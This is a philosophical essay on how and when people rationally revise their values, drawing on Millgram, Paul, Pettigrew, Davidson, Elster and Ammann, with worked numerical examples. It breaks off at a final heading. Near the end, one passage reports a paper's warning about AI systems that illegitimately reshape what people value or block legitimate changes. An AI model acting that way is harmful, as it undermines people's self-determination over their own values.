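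Simon could protect his faith in the same way, by treating each unanswered prayer as a test. He would then keep his end, but his wish to keep it is not evidence that God exists. If he had good grounds for giving up his faith, those grounds also count against an explanation he adopts only to keep his end.

### What the discovery supports

If Simon has good grounds for believing that God doesn't exist, they also support his decision to stop doing things that only made sense as obedience. They don't show that obeying God would have been a bad thing to want if God had existed, so he can go on wishing without making a mistake. If he had learned only that he got his faith from his parents, God might still exist, and that would raise a different question. Clara's reason for keeping her end is simpler, because nothing she learned was about whether helping the poor is good.

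Whether Simon has a reason to go on giving depends on what he cared about when he believed in God. If he remembers imagining that God had ordered him to let a beggar starve, and being horrified for the beggar's sake, then he already cared about poor people apart from what God wanted. He therefore still has an end that can support his giving, and losing his faith has only made it easier to notice.

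If he would have obeyed without regret, the discovery gives him no reason to prefer the poor to his own comfort. He can still decide to care about them, and his other ends may support that decision, as Tom's supported his new idea of fatherhood. He may want to stay close to Clara, for instance, or be unable to bear wasting what he has learned about running a soup kitchen. If his other ends give equal support to devoting himself to chess, he has to choose, and God's nonexistence gives him no reason to pick one over the other.

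## How experience gives people ends they did not have

Simon could also find out what to care about by trying things. If he keeps the soup kitchen open because he has no better idea, he may notice after a few months that he looks forward to going there, or that he dreads it. In *Pleasure in Practical Reasoning* (1993), the philosopher Elijah Millgram argues that such feelings are evidence about what is worth wanting, so people can learn new ends from experience much as they learn facts. In the Conversations with Tyler interview *Elijah Millgram on the Philosophical Life*, he says that people often attend to experience when working out the facts but discount it when deciding what to do, because they assume they already know what they want.

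### Learning an end from instances

One of Millgram's examples comes from an acquaintance, Michelle, whose company looks after plants in offices. One tree had lost almost all its leaves. To save the company the cost of a new one, she pruned it, watered it carefully and applied rooting hormone, and it recovered. The work thrilled her. She came to want to care for trees for their own sake and, more generally, to use her own skill to bring living things back to health. She decided that her next job would involve this kind of work.

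Pat, who was waitressing to support herself while she tried to become a dancer in New York, learned from how miserable the work made her. She started each job keenly but soon hated it, fought with the boss and got fired, and each job ended sooner than the last. Eventually she thought, "I'm crying all the time, so I must not be doing the right thing." By then she couldn't pay her rent or run her errands, but she noticed that the things that were good for her were still going smoothly. On the first day of another job, she quit before taking an order.

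Millgram compares these feelings to the belief someone forms when she opens a refrigerator and sees a carton of milk. She doesn't infer that there is milk from anything else she believes. She could be wrong, and she needed to know what milk cartons look like, but her belief responds to what is in the refrigerator. He argues that pleasure is a similar judgement about value. Enjoying an activity means finding it desirable while doing it, and finding it unpleasant means judging it undesirable. He distinguishes pleasure from a sensation such as a tickle, because a person can be too absorbed to notice that she is enjoying herself.

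People can then generalise. If Michelle finds it thrilling to revive one tree and then another, she can conclude that reviving trees is worth doing. If she notices that she particularly enjoys the challenge, she can look for similar challenges in other work with living things.

This offers an answer to Piper, who asked what could justify the desires that reasoning about ends starts from. On Millgram's view, those desires can be based on judgements that respond to the world, as Tom's idea of living well came to be based on his certainty about the conversations in the car. Experience can also help someone specify a vague end. Suppose a man wants an entertaining evening and hears of a mime troupe that imitates inanimate objects. He can't work out from the meaning of "entertaining" whether the show would count, and a description of it may not help, but he can find out by going or by asking somebody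 who has been.

### Whether pleasure is the goal or the evidence

A hedonist, who thinks that people ultimately want only pleasure, would say that Michelle has no new end, because she always wanted pleasure and has just discovered that trees provide it. Millgram replies that this mistakes pleasure, which is evidence that something is worth wanting, for the goal itself. He compares pleasure to conviction. People usually finish an inquiry with more convictions, but they were looking for the truth. Someone who wanted only to feel convinced could listen to persuasive salesmen, but they would stop convincing her once she realised that she was listening only for that feeling. Similarly, he thinks, pleasures become hollow for someone who seeks them without caring whether their objects are worth anything.

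This seems too strong as a general claim, since people can take a hot bath purely for pleasure and still enjoy it. Millgram can say that they want the warmth and find it desirable when they get it, but he admits that his account has to be stretched somewhat to cover such cases. Michelle's case is easier to settle, because if she wanted only the thrill and a drug could give her the same thrill without any trees, she would have no reason to prefer the trees.

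Boredom raises a different problem, because looking repeatedly at the milk in the refrigerator makes us surer that it is there, but a twentieth glass of milk gives less pleasure than the first. Millgram answers that the twentieth glass really is less desirable, so the fading pleasure is accurate. He compares this to a bank that charges three dollars for each account statement. Each new statement shows less money, and each is correct. He also accepts that people enjoy different things, and argues that much of this is because different things are desirable for different people.

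Both replies are sensible, but they make it hard to see how a feeling could be wrong. If an activity's value always rose and fell with a person's enjoyment of it, her enjoyment would not be evidence of anything further. Millgram does allow for mistakes, and gives the example of a drug addict's pleasure. To recognise such mistakes, a person needs ways of checking her feelings.

### Whether experience only reveals or causes a liking

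A Humean can accept Michelle's story without accepting that she learned what was worth wanting. By Fehige's definition of desire, she may already have wanted to revive trees, because the thought would have pleased her if she had pictured it fully. Working on the tree would then only have revealed that desire. Or the work may have made her like reviving trees without giving her a reason to, just as years on ships gave Allport's sailor a new liking.

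We can partly test this by asking what would make Michelle change her mind. Suppose she remembers that she had just started taking an antidepressant, or that a colleague she was falling in love with had helped her with the tree. If the work merely caused her to like trees, she may go on liking them despite the memory. If she took her pleasure as evidence about the work, she now has a reason to doubt that evidence and to try another tree alone. Pat had already been able to check her experience in a similar way. She had held several waitressing jobs, so one bad boss couldn't explain her misery. Her despair affected the rest of her life too, but she could still compare waitressing with the things that were going well.

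People often question their feelings in this way, which suggests that they treat those feelings as evidence. The Humean can still say that the feelings are evidence only of what they will go on liking. For activities such as dancing or gardening, the disagreement may be small, because an activity that suits a person is partly worth doing for that reason. But if Simon dreads the soup kitchen, he may have learned only that someone else should work there, since his dread doesn't show that feeding hungry people is worthless. Millgram doesn't claim that pleasure is the only sign of value, and he even suggests that it may mislead people about altruistic acts. His argument is therefore strongest for ends whose value depends on how the person responds to them.

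### Choices that cannot be tried out first

Michelle could try reviving a tree and then go back to ordering new ones. In *Transformative Experience* (2014), the philosopher L. A. Paul discusses experiences that people can't sample in this way. An experience is epistemically transformative if it teaches someone what something is like and they couldn't have learned this without it, as when they taste durian fruit for the first time. It is personally transformative if it changes their core preferences. Paul calls an experience transformative if it does both, and her main example is having a first child.

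Suppose Leila is deciding whether to have a child. To compare the expected utilities of her two options, she needs a utility for every outcome. Her relationship may last or end, and her finances may be stable or not. That makes four possible situations, and eight outcomes, because she could have a child or not in each situation.

Paul thinks that Leila has no utilities for the four outcomes in which she has a child, where an outcome's utility is roughly how good it would be for her to live through it. People usually judge this by imagining what living through it would be like, and Leila can't imagine being a parent. Statistics about other parents won't tell her what it would be like for her, and Paul thinks that if she chose based on them alone, the choice would not be authentically hers. Leila also doesn't know which preferences she would have as a parent, or whether to judge by those or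 by the ones she has now.

Reuter and Messerli replied in 2018 that people can often decide without filling this gap. Suppose Leila gives a weight of 0.4 to what her partner wants, 0.35 to money and 0.25 to what parenthood would be like. Her partner wants a child, so that consideration scores 1 for having one and 0 against. Money scores 0.5 either way. Leaving out the unknown experience,

Having a child: 0.4 × 1 + 0.35 × 0.5 = 0.575

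Not having one: 0.4 × 0 + 0.35 × 0.5 = 0.175

Even if the experience counted entirely against having a child, it would add only 0.25 to the second total, bringing it to 0.425. Leila can therefore decide without knowing what parenthood is like. She can decide this way only if she gives the unknown experience less than half the weight. Reuter and Messerli asked people how much such considerations mattered to them, and the answers often made such a decision possible. Paul and two colleagues object that people may give the experience little weight just because they find it hard to assess.

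Other philosophers think people who know Leila well can tell her how good parenthood would be for her, even if they can't convey what it feels like. Mathony and Messerli also found that people mispredict their future happiness about equally often whether or not an experience is transformative. This counts against the idea that the outcomes of transformative choices are especially hard to foresee, though the felt value Paul has in mind may include more than happiness.

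Paul's solution is that Leila should ask whether she wants to discover what parenthood is like and who she would become. She can judge that now, but doing so no longer involves imagining her future from the inside, which Paul had required for an authentic choice. McCoy and Ullman (2019), in *Transformative Decisions and Their Discontents*, ask whether people facing such choices have any preferences on which to base a decision. If Leila is still forming hers as she deliberates, she may not yet have even present preferences to guide her.

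Paul's examples also limit what Millgram's evidence can show. If Leila has a child and adores it, she has found raising a child desirable by experiencing it. But parenthood has also changed the preferences she judges it by. Her delight supports going on as a parent, but it is much weaker evidence that she was mistaken when she preferred a life without children.

### Big decisions

Edna Ullmann-Margalit had raised a similar problem decades earlier. In *Big Decisions* (2006), she compares decision theory to Newton's physics, which works for middle-sized objects but not for atoms or the vastness of outer space. Decision theory, she suggests, works only for middle-sized decisions. In a small decision, such as picking one of several identical boxes of corn flakes (Oxford University Press, 2021), there is nothing to deliberate about. A big decision, such as whether to emigrate or have a child,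 is difficult because it may change the values the person would use to compare the options.

Ullmann-Margalit calls a big decision "opting" if it transforms the person, can't be reversed, is made in full awareness, and involves a rejected option that casts a lasting shadow. Leila, for example, might wonder for decades about the life she turned down. In *Opting*, a summary from the mid-1980s, Ullmann-Margalit contrasts this with converting and with drifting, in which a person is carried along. Allport's student, who chose a course for its convenient hour, seems to have drifted into his life's work.

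Ullmann-Margalit proposes that people facing such a choice should ask which preferences they would prefer to have. Leila may enjoy her freedom but wish she preferred being at home with a child. But this wish could change too, and then she would have the same problem again. Piper's question about Frankfurt's view also applies here, since it is unclear why a wish about her preferences should have more authority than the preferences themselves.

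### Sharing a decision among past, present and future selves

The philosopher Richard Pettigrew spent a long time trying to decide whether to adopt a child, and wrote a book about the problem. He summarises his answer in Open for Debate's *Choosing for Changing Selves* (2021). He proposes that a person should think of herself as a group of selves with different values, for which her present self happens to be making the decision. She owes some weight to her future selves, because her decision affects them. If her past selves made sacrifices that put her where she is, she may owe them something as well. The value of an outcome is then a weighted average:

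U(outcome) = w₁ × U(past) + w₂ × U(present) + w₃ × U(future)

where each U is how much that self values the outcome, and the weights add up to 1.

Suppose that at twenty-five Leila longed for a family and saved for one. She now prefers her freedom, but expects to love a child if she has one. To estimate how much she would value being a parent, she asks parents who were once like her. She concludes that there is an 80 per cent chance she would value it at 10 and a 20 per cent chance she would regret it and value it at 5, which gives an expected value of 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 5 = 9. If she stays childless, she expects to value that life as much as she does now.

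| | Life with a child | Life without one |
|---|---|---|
| Past Leila | 8 | 4 |
| Present Leila | 3 | 7 |
| Future Leila, living that life | 9 | 7 |

If only her present values counted, as some decision theorists think, she would stay childless. On Pettigrew's view, the answer depends on the weights:

| Weight of past, present and future | Life with a child | Life without one |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1, 0.6, 0.3 | 0.8 + 1.8 + 2.7 = 5.3 | 0.4 + 4.2 + 2.1 = 6.7 |
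| 0.1, 0.3, 0.6 | 0.8 + 0.9 + 5.4 = 7.1 | 0.4 + 2.1 + 4.2 = 6.7 |
| 0.1, 0.4, 0.5 | 0.8 + 1.2 + 4.5 = 6.5 | 0.4 + 2.8 + 3.5 = 6.7 |
| 0.3, 0.4, 0.3 | 2.4 + 1.2 + 2.7 = 6.3 | 1.2 + 2.8 + 2.1 = 6.1 |

If Leila gives her past self a weight of 0.1, she should have a child as long as her present self gets less than about 0.37. If her present self gets 0.4, she should stay childless, unless she thinks she owes her younger self more. If she gives her past and future selves 0.3 each, she should have a child. Leila could agree with Pettigrew about everything and still not know what to do, because he thinks her duties to her other selves limit which weights she can choose but don't determine them exactly.

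The numbers must also be on a common scale. A person's utilities show how much she wants things relative to one another, so halving them all changes none of her preferences. But if we halve both of future Leila's numbers, a life without a child scores 4.6 and a life with one scores 4.4, under the same weights that previously favoured having a child. The same problem arises when Leila averages what different parents tell her.

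Pettigrew thinks a person making a choice may give more weight to selves whose values are closer to her present ones. This helps a student who despises money but expects to care about it later, and who doesn't want that expectation alone to make him study business. But it also allows a selfish man to discount a future self who would be kinder. Pettigrew lets moral considerations affect the weights too, which could correct this, but the selfish man would then need another way to find out which values are better. The weighted average can help people choose before they change, but it can't show whether what they will go through supports their new ends.

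### Why the same experience changes one person and not another

Parenthood teaches people something, even if they couldn't have learned it beforehand. But in a case from the philosophical literature on preference change, someone's preference changes without any new information. Two medical students, Doyle and Paris, prefer medicine to physics equally strongly. Both see a patient die tragically, and it affects them equally. Neither learns anything new about the work, since they already knew that patients die and had a good idea of how it would feel. Afterwards Doyle prefers physics and switches degrees, while Paris still prefers medicine and stays.

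The proposed explanation is that preferences differ in robustness as well as strength. The lover who lost interest within days had a strong but fragile preference. Most people only weakly prefer having $1,010 in the bank to having $1,000, but reversing that preference might take a conversion to a religion that values poverty.

We can give each preference a numerical level of commitment, which measures how intense an experience must be to overturn it. Each experience has an intensity on the same scale and suggests a particular new preference. The patient's death suggests preferring physics to medicine, with an intensity of 7. Doyle changes his preference because his commitment to preferring medicine is 6, while Paris keeps hers because her commitment is 8.

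If a change would affect several preferences, the model adds up the person's commitments to the ones they would abandon and selects the new ranking with the smallest total. Suppose Doyle originally ranked medicine first, physics second and biology last, and his commitment to preferring medicine to biology was 3. If he only swaps medicine and physics, he overrides a commitment of 6. If he also moves medicine below biology, he overrides 6 + 3 = 9. The model therefore selects the simple swap, and predicts that he will make it because 7 is more than 6. Haret and Wallner's procedure also prioritizes some comparisons over others, but it takes the new preference as given, whereas this model also predicts whether the person will acquire it.

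The model is still a hypothesis. Its proponents suggest measuring intensity by how pleasant or unpleasant an experience is, but they acknowledge that intensity will be hard to measure independently of the change in preference. Commitment also needs an independent measure, because without one, saying that Paris was more committed adds little to saying that she didn't change her mind.

The model's proponents also think it describes how a rational person should change. It makes sense to resist small shocks, since a student who reconsidered her degree every time she got a paper cut would never finish it. But an intense experience isn't necessarily a good reason to change. If Doyle had turned against medicine after a car crash on the way to a lecture, the crash might have been just as intense, but he would have learned nothing about medicine from it.

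Millgram might say that Doyle's distress was evidence that medicine didn't suit him. But Doyle had expected this distress, so he should have taken it into account when he chose medicine. If it was worse than he expected, he did learn something, but that is a different case from the one described. In the case described, the death caused his new preference without giving him a reason for it. Real students would rarely be so well prepared, so a real Doyle might well have a reason to leave.

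### Trying to value something more

Callard is interested in people who, unlike Doyle, set out to change what they want, and she calls their effort aspiration. In her conversation with Hanson on Minds Almost Meeting, she says that valuing something means believing that it is valuable, wanting to engage with it, and being open to feelings about it, such as loss or anger. Callard thinks square dancing is valuable and is glad it exists, but she has no interest in it, so she doesn't value it in this sense. Martin was in a similar position if he believed that the bog's survival was good but didn't yet care about it.

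An aspirant already values something a little and suspects that it deserves to be valued more. Callard's example is reading the French philosopher Michel Foucault. She hopes that his book will improve her notion of a good idea, which she thinks may be faulty, so she doesn't simply check whether the book contains any good ideas. By contrast, when she looks for her keys, she knows what they look like and can stop as soon as she sees them. She has a reason to read Foucault, but she knows it is incomplete. If asked what was so good about the book, she could give only a vague answer, and she would expect to give a better one after reading it.

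This differs from Kate's choice of surgery, which served her existing wish for a career. Callard similarly describes someone who tries to enjoy exercise because it would make her healthier, a reason she already has in full before she starts. An aspirant might instead take exercise classes because she dimly sees something good in exercise itself and wants to see it more clearly. What she learns in the classes can then give her reasons to value exercise for itself, whereas the health benefits would only give her a reason to have that value.

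Aspiration also makes Paul's problem less severe for some choices. Callard can read one chapter, find that she understands a little more, and use this to decide whether to read the next. She never has to compare her whole present outlook with one she can't imagine. Leila can't become a parent gradually in this way, although she can look after her niece for a weekend.

### Whether any cause will do

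Hanson objects that aspiration is only one of many ways for people to change their values. They also absorb values from films and from the people around them. He says that someone who starts a process because she knows it will change her values has used it to change them. For example, she could spend time with people whose values are very different from hers. She could also think harder about where her values lead, since she will probably draw back from a value once she sees that it has horrific consequences.

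Callard answers that a person can bring about a change in her values without improving them. Dying would remove all her values, but nobody would recommend it as a way of revising them. Similarly, she might have good reasons to take a pill that made her believe it was snowing, but taking it would not be a way of checking whether it was. Questioning a belief properly means asking whether it is true, and Callard thinks the corresponding activity for values is trying to appreciate things for the value they really have. When we choose our company in order to change, we arrange for our values to be changed, but we don't change them ourselves.

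Hanson asks why he should care which changes count as his own doing, as long as the process works. I think Callard is right that he should care, because whether the process works depends on what he wants from it. The pill is as good as the book if he wants any change at all, but to get better values he needs a process that responds to what is good about the things he would come to value. His remark that people fill their heads too hastily suggests that he does want better values.

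She is less convincing when she sets aside thinking about consequences on the grounds that people already do it all the time. Hanson replies that people already aspire too, and could do more of both. Someone who gives up a value because she learns that it does harm can be revising it rationally, even if she wasn't aspiring to anything. Friends can also change a person's values in different ways. A man might come to love opera because his new friends point out things in the music that he had missed, or because he wants to be like them. Only the first gives him a reason to love the music, though he may have chosen the friends for the same purpose in either case.

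Aspirants can also be wrong about what they hope to find. A recruit to a cult may feel that he has glimpsed something wonderful and must work to see the rest, and the leaders will tell him that his doubts only show how far he has to go. Like Callard with Foucault, he is acting on a reason he knows is incomplete. He might take his boredom and unhappiness as evidence that there is nothing there, as Pat did with waitressing, though a good book can also be dull for the first hundred pages. It would be stronger evidence if, after a year, he still couldn't point to anything he had come to understand and the leaders were still asking him to wait.

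## Causes that change values without giving a reason

A cult might make a recruit love its cause without showing him anything good about it, through a week of little sleep, constant company and a lot of singing. Envy, fear and embarrassment can also change what a person cares about without giving her a reason for the change.

### Thoughts that cause what they do not support

Davidson's *Paradoxes of Irrationality* (1982) asks how people can be irrational. We normally explain what people think and do by giving their reasons, which makes their thoughts and actions look sensible. If we explain an irrational thought too well, we seem to have made it rational.

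His simplest example is a young man who wishes he had a well-turned calf and comes to believe that he has one because he wishes it. The belief gives him pleasure, so he has a reason to want to have it, but his wish isn't evidence that the belief is true. The country that came to want retaliation because wanting it would deter an enemy was in a similar position.

The same desire can be both a reason and a mere cause. In a story that Davidson adapts from Freud, a man walking in a park throws a branch off the path into a hedge. On the tram home he realises that it may stick out and hurt somebody. He weighs the danger against the trouble of going back, decides he should stay on the tram, and gets off anyway. His wish to move the branch is a reason for going back, and he has already taken it into account. But the wish also makes him ignore his principle that he should do what he judges best, and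 in that role it is only a cause, because it is no argument against the principle.

A cause with no content, such as heroin, can't be a good or a bad reason for a change in values. The letter about the death changed the man through its content, but that content didn't support the change.

Davidson uses an example with two people to explain how one thought can cause another without being a reason for it. Suppose you want your neighbour to come into your garden, so you grow a beautiful flower there. She wants a closer look and comes in. Your wish caused hers, but it wasn't her reason for coming, and she may know nothing about it. Davidson suggests that a single mind can contain partly separate groups of beliefs and wants, each fairly consistent in itself, which affect one another much as you affected your neighbour. He thinks the groups can overlap, and that we needn't imagine them as little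 people inside the head.

Amen's *Davidson on Irrationality and Division* defends this account against John Heil, who finds a divided mind implausible and thinks other models can explain irrationality without it. But both sides can agree that the young man's wish caused his belief without giving him a reason to think it true, and only that point is needed to study how goals change.

A change without a reason is not always a fault. When someone hums a tune to remember a name, one thought causes another without supporting it, and Davidson doesn't call this irrational. He thinks an attitude is irrational only if it conflicts with the person's other attitudes or principles. For example, a man who is ashamed of being short is irrational if he believes that people should be ashamed only of what they are responsible for, and that he isn't responsible for his height. The grieving man may have no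 such conflict. People can also be irrational by failing to change, as when someone accepts a fact that by his own standards should change what he wants, but still wants the same thing.

### Why self-improvement looks similar

At the end of the essay, Davidson observes that some of the changes people most admire have the same structure. Suppose Joan envies her sister's money and is ashamed of her envy. She stops asking what her sister's things cost and starts sending her presents, and after a year she no longer feels envious. Her shame explains the change, but it gave her no reason to think her sister's money less enviable. According to Davidson, reasons like hers for changing oneself are "necessarily extrinsic to the contents of the views or values to undergo change". He concludes that a theory that couldn't explain irrationality couldn't explain self-improvement either.

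We admire Joan and not the young man partly because Joan acted on a reason. Her shame was a good reason to send the presents, whereas the young man's wish produced a belief without his deciding to do anything. But her shame justifies only her efforts, not the attitude they produced.

Davidson's "necessarily" also seems too strong. Tom changed his idea of fatherhood partly because he valued honesty and fairness. Those values were separate from the one he was revising, but they could support his new idea because they were relevant to what a good father does. Davidson's description fits people who treat a desire as a nuisance and train themselves out of it, but it fits less well when someone criticises a value by thinking about what that value is for.

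### Sour grapes and character planning

The social theorist Jon Elster similarly distinguished two ways in which people come to want what they can get. *Sour grapes*, a chapter of his 1983 book of the same name, starts from the fable of the fox who can't reach some grapes and decides that they are sour. Utilitarians who measure welfare by how far people get what they want would find that the fox loses nothing by being unable to eat the grapes, even though he thinks they are sour only because he can't have them. Elster calls preferences of this kind adaptive.

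Elster gives the example of someone who fails to get a promotion. She might tell herself that her superiors fear her ability, which is a comforting mistake about the facts. She might decide that the top job isn't worth having, which is sour grapes. Or she might notice her frustration and deliberately learn to enjoy the free time her present job leaves her. Elster calls this last response character planning, and sees nothing wrong with it.

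The results may differ as well as the process. A planner can try to match her wants exactly to her opportunities, whereas people who adapt without noticing tend to go too far and settle for less than they could have had. They also usually come to think less of what they can't get, while a planner tries to think better of what she can get. But Elster accepts that we generally have to look at how a want developed to tell the two apart.

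A study of American soldiers found more frustration about promotion in the services where promotion was more likely. The sociologist Robert Merton attributed this to frequent promotions raising hopes too high. Elster suggests that where promotion was rare, soldiers may have stopped wanting it, and that better chances freed them to want it again. If he is right, the more contented soldiers were not better off in every respect.

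Elster also distinguishes adapting from learning. A farm worker who moves to a city may come to prefer it because she finds out what city life is like, or because she gets used to it. If she would prefer the country again after moving back, Elster takes this as a sign that she had only got used to the city. The sign is imperfect because addiction, like learning, can change preferences permanently, and people who learn something may later learn more and change their minds.

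Another check is whether the person could have chosen otherwise. Elster argues that a lack of alternatives can't have shaped someone's desire to do something if she knows she is free to do it or not. This seems right when the person has always had alternatives. But a desire can outlast the conditions that produced it, as in Allport's examples. A woman who came to prefer staying at home when no employer would hire her might still prefer it after employers become willing to.

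Colburn (2011), in *Autonomy and adaptive preferences*, argues that Elster never settles what separates sour grapes from character planning. Elster sometimes says that sour grapes is a purely causal process, but planning has causes too. Sometimes he says that it happens unconsciously, but so does getting hungry, which doesn't threaten a person's independence. He also says that drives shape adaptive preferences, while preferences about one's own preferences guide planning. But a wife brought up to be obedient may want to want to wash the dishes, and that desire may unconsciously suppress her reluctance. Her case fits Elster's description of planning, but she seems less free than if she hadn't washed the dishes.

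Colburn proposes that a person is *necessarily* unaware of what explains their adaptive preference. This fits the fox well, because he would find it hard to go on thinking the grapes sour if he realised he thought so only because they were too high. But it doesn't fit every cause that isn't a reason. Davidson thinks the young man may know why he believes his calf is well turned, and still believe it.

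Bovens (1992), in *Sour grapes and character planning*, argues that character planning leaves a person with coherent preferences and sour grapes does not. The fox still likes ripe grapes in general, so his dislike of these ones doesn't fit. The woman who says the top job isn't worth having has a similar clash if she still envies anyone else who gets one. But an adaptive preference might spread until it no longer clashed with any others. A fox who came to dislike all fruit would have coherent preferences but no better reason for his new tastes.

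Character planning differs from rational revision. A woman who takes up gardening to fill her evenings may discover that it is worth caring about only once she starts.

### Learning where a value came from

A person may discover one of these causes years later. Simon, for example, might realise that he believed in God only because his parents did. Robin Hanson thinks nearly everyone should expect to make such discoveries. On Minds Almost Meeting, he argues for reconsidering hastily acquired values because people acquire a huge number of values in one short life and don't have time to think about the context and the alternatives each time.

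Callard replies that a person can doubt her belief that something is valuable, but not the wants and feelings that go with it, because those can't be true or false. Someone can want to stay up late and wish she didn't, without doubting that she wants to. Hanson answers that he means only that people should consider whether to keep each value or exchange it for another. This avoids her objection but weakens his argument, because a carelessly formed belief is more likely to be false, while a carelessly formed want is worse only by some further standard, such as how well it suits the rest of the person's life.

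The philosopher G. A. Cohen raised a harder version of the problem in *If You're an Egalitarian, How Come You're So Rich?* (2000). He had studied at Oxford, where most philosophers of his generation accepted a sharp distinction between statements that are true because of what their words mean and statements that are true because of facts. Philosophers trained at Harvard mostly rejected it. Cohen thought he would probably have rejected it too if he had gone to Harvard, but that having studied at Oxford was no reason to accept it. He couldn't easily say that the Harvard philosophers had missed something, because they knew the same arguments he did. He saw the same problem for religious and political convictions, including the egalitarian ones he owed to his upbringing in a communist family in Montreal.

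Probabilities can show how much a discovery like this should matter. Suppose a woman thinks, from the arguments alone, that there is a 60 per cent chance that equality matters in itself. She also feels sure that it does, and assumes she would be four times as likely to feel this way if it were true than if it were false. The feeling raises the odds from 60:40 to 240:40, so she becomes about 86 per cent confident. Then she learns that her parents would have given her the same feeling whether or not equality mattered. The feeling is no longer evidence, so her confidence should return to 60 per cent. It shouldn't fall further, because she has learned nothing that counts against the view that equality matters.

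An origin alone doesn't show that a value is mistaken, though it may remove support that a person thought she had. Elster makes a similar point about wishful thinking. A man who believes he is about to be promoted because he wants it to be true may also have excellent evidence that it is. Most people who believe in germs also got that belief from their upbringing, but their teachers were passing on the results of experiments that would probably have come out differently if there were no germs. The crucial question about a value is whether there was any similar check on the people who passed it on. A sceptic who thinks there is nothing for values to get right will say that no such check ever exists, but on that view values can't be wrong either, so an unflattering origin is no objection to them.

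Learning where a value came from can also change it without giving a reason to change it. A man might discover that he loves a tune because it was in an advertisement he heard as a child, and find that he can no longer enjoy it, even though he has learned nothing bad about the tune.

Richard Brandt proposed a test of desires that doesn't depend on where they came from. In *A Theory of the Good and the Right* (1979), he calls a desire rational if it would survive "cognitive psychotherapy", in which a person repeatedly and vividly pictures the relevant facts without anyone persuading, rewarding or flattering her. Suppose a woman who often went hungry as a child still fills her cellar with tins of food. If regularly picturing the full shelves, her healthy bank balance and the shop across the road would stop her wanting more tins, Brandt would call her desire irrational. If she would still want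 them, he would call it rational, even if it came entirely from her childhood hunger.

This test gives facts a larger role in criticising fundamental ends than Hume allowed. But a desire fails it whenever picturing the facts would extinguish the desire, whether or not those facts count against it. Someone who repeatedly pictured what happens to a meal in the stomach might lose his enthusiasm for dinner parties, even though nothing about digestion makes them less worth having. And a torturer might still love his work however much accurate information he had about his victims.

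### Four tests for a rational revision

So far, a revision has counted as rational if the content of what someone learned or thought through supports her new goal, and she changed because of that content. Three other tests are plausible: whether the change would reverse if the information proved false, whether her earlier or later self endorses the change, and whether she controlled the process. Three cases show how easily these tests can give different results.

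In the first case, the grieving man learns that the letter was about a stranger with the same name, and soon loves parties again. In the second, a clerk bored by filing pays a hypnotist to make her love it. The hypnotist succeeds, and she is delighted. In the third, Frank grew up in a family of landlords and despised their tenants. On a train, he reluctantly listens to a tenant describe four families that Frank's father evicted while someone in the house was dying. Frank has always thought it shameful to treat a sick person like that, and he comes to care about the tenants for their own sake. One of the four stories later proves false, but the other three are true.

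| | Does the content support the change? | Does the change reverse when the information proves false? | Do the earlier and later selves both endorse it? | Does the person control the process? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grieving man | No | Yes | No | No |
| Clerk | No | There was no information | Yes | Yes |
| Frank | Yes | No | No, his earlier self would have despised it | No |

The grieving man passes the reversal test although nothing in the letter justified his change. His recovery shows that the news was keeping him away from parties, but a cause can do that without being a reason. Frank fails the test because he has three other good reasons. If all four stories had proved false, we might expect him to reconsider, but by then he could have learned more about the tenants and come to care about them for other reasons.

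The clerk's earlier and later selves both approve of the change, even though she has learned nothing good about filing. An easier endorsement test that required only the later self's approval would pass any cult whose methods worked. If the test required only the earlier self's approval, Frank could never learn that his old standards were wrong. Real people might also approve of a change for good or bad reasons, and the test doesn't distinguish between them.

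The clerk also controlled the process, since she chose the hypnotist and the result. Frank controlled very little, which is partly to his credit. If he could have decided in advance what the tenant's stories would make him care about, he wouldn't have been responding to them. A person needs some control over her inquiry, so that she can ask questions, check what people tell her and take time to think, but she shouldn't decide its outcome in advance.

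The test of content handles all three cases well, but it has a counterexample. Suppose a man reads that the river in his town is home to the last eels in the county, which is a good reason to care about it. The word "eels" reminds him of his dead grandfather, who fished for them, and in his grief he becomes attached to the river. What he read supports his new end and also caused it. But he would have become just as attached if he had read that the eels were thriving, or that they were vermin. To pass the test properly, he would have to become attached to the river because he sees that the eels' situation counts in favour of protecting it. Davidson recognises a similar problem for actions but sets it aside. In his problem, a belief and a desire cause an action that they would justify, but they are not the person's reasons for it.

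### Legitimate and illegitimate change

Someone can also manipulate another person by giving him real reasons. An army recruiter might show a boy a dozen truthful films about friendship between soldiers and none about the wounded. If the boy comes to want a soldier's life because of the films, they support his new goal and he has responded to them as reasons. He has changed his goal rationally given the evidence he has, but the recruiter chose that evidence.

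Nora Ammann's account of value change covers how the change comes about. In *1. Premise one*, Ammann (2023) first argues that people's values do change. A person may replace a value, add one or refine one. Ammann counts a change as genuine only if it could have gone another way, since otherwise an existing value has merely unfolded. A child who hates violence might grow up to be a pacifist, or might decide that only a powerful state can keep the peace. If nobody could have known which, it adds little to say that she had the adult value all along. Ammann also argues that people meet situations they have never imagined, so they can't have had values about all of them from the start.

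She then distinguishes legitimate changes from illegitimate ones. She takes the word "legitimate" from political philosophy, where it describes the procedures of institutions. Her preliminary account depends on self-determination, roughly how far a person can influence the change as it happens, for instance by correcting its course. The recruiter interferes with this if he keeps the boy from asking about the wounded. The case is less clear if he doesn't mention them but the boy is free to ask.

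This standard is different from the one for rational revision. The clerk's change could be legitimate if she could have stopped the hypnotist at any time, but nothing she learned supports it. A lecturer who locked the doors might give his audience excellent reasons, but his method would be illegitimate. In other cases, such as Leila's choice to have a child, a person knowingly gives up the chance to turn back. Self-determination doesn't settle these cases, because the person uses it to limit what she can do later.

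*Value Malleability and its implication for AI alignment* applies the distinction to AI systems, which are increasingly able to influence what people value. It warns against systems that cause illegitimate changes and systems that prevent legitimate ones. An adviser who kept Frank away from tenants to protect his old values would have prevented a legitimate change.

### Whether the line is sharp

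It is fairly easy to tell a reason from a mere cause when we look at a single consideration. The eels' decline is a reason to protect the river, but the grandfather's fishing trips aren't, unless the man cares about the river as part of his family's history. The distinction is less clear for a whole change in values, because a consideration can give strong or weak support and most changes have several causes.

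The model that explained why Doyle left medicine and Paris stayed illustrates this. Suppose Frank's commitment to his old attitude is 6, so only a push greater than 6 can change it. The tenant's stories push him with a force of 4, and the tender mood he has been in since his own mother fell ill adds 3. The total is 7, so he changes, though neither would have been enough alone. If the stories had pushed with a force of 7, he would have changed in any mood. Nobody can measure such forces precisely, and they may not simply add up, but the example shows how a change can depend partly on reasons and partly on mere causes.

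This means that a person can change for a reason to a greater or lesser degree, but the mood is still not a reason. If Frank's mother recovers and he starts to suspect that he was only being sentimental, he can look at the eviction records again. If they persuade him now, he will have good grounds for a goal he first adopted partly without them.

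## What experiments show about people changing their values

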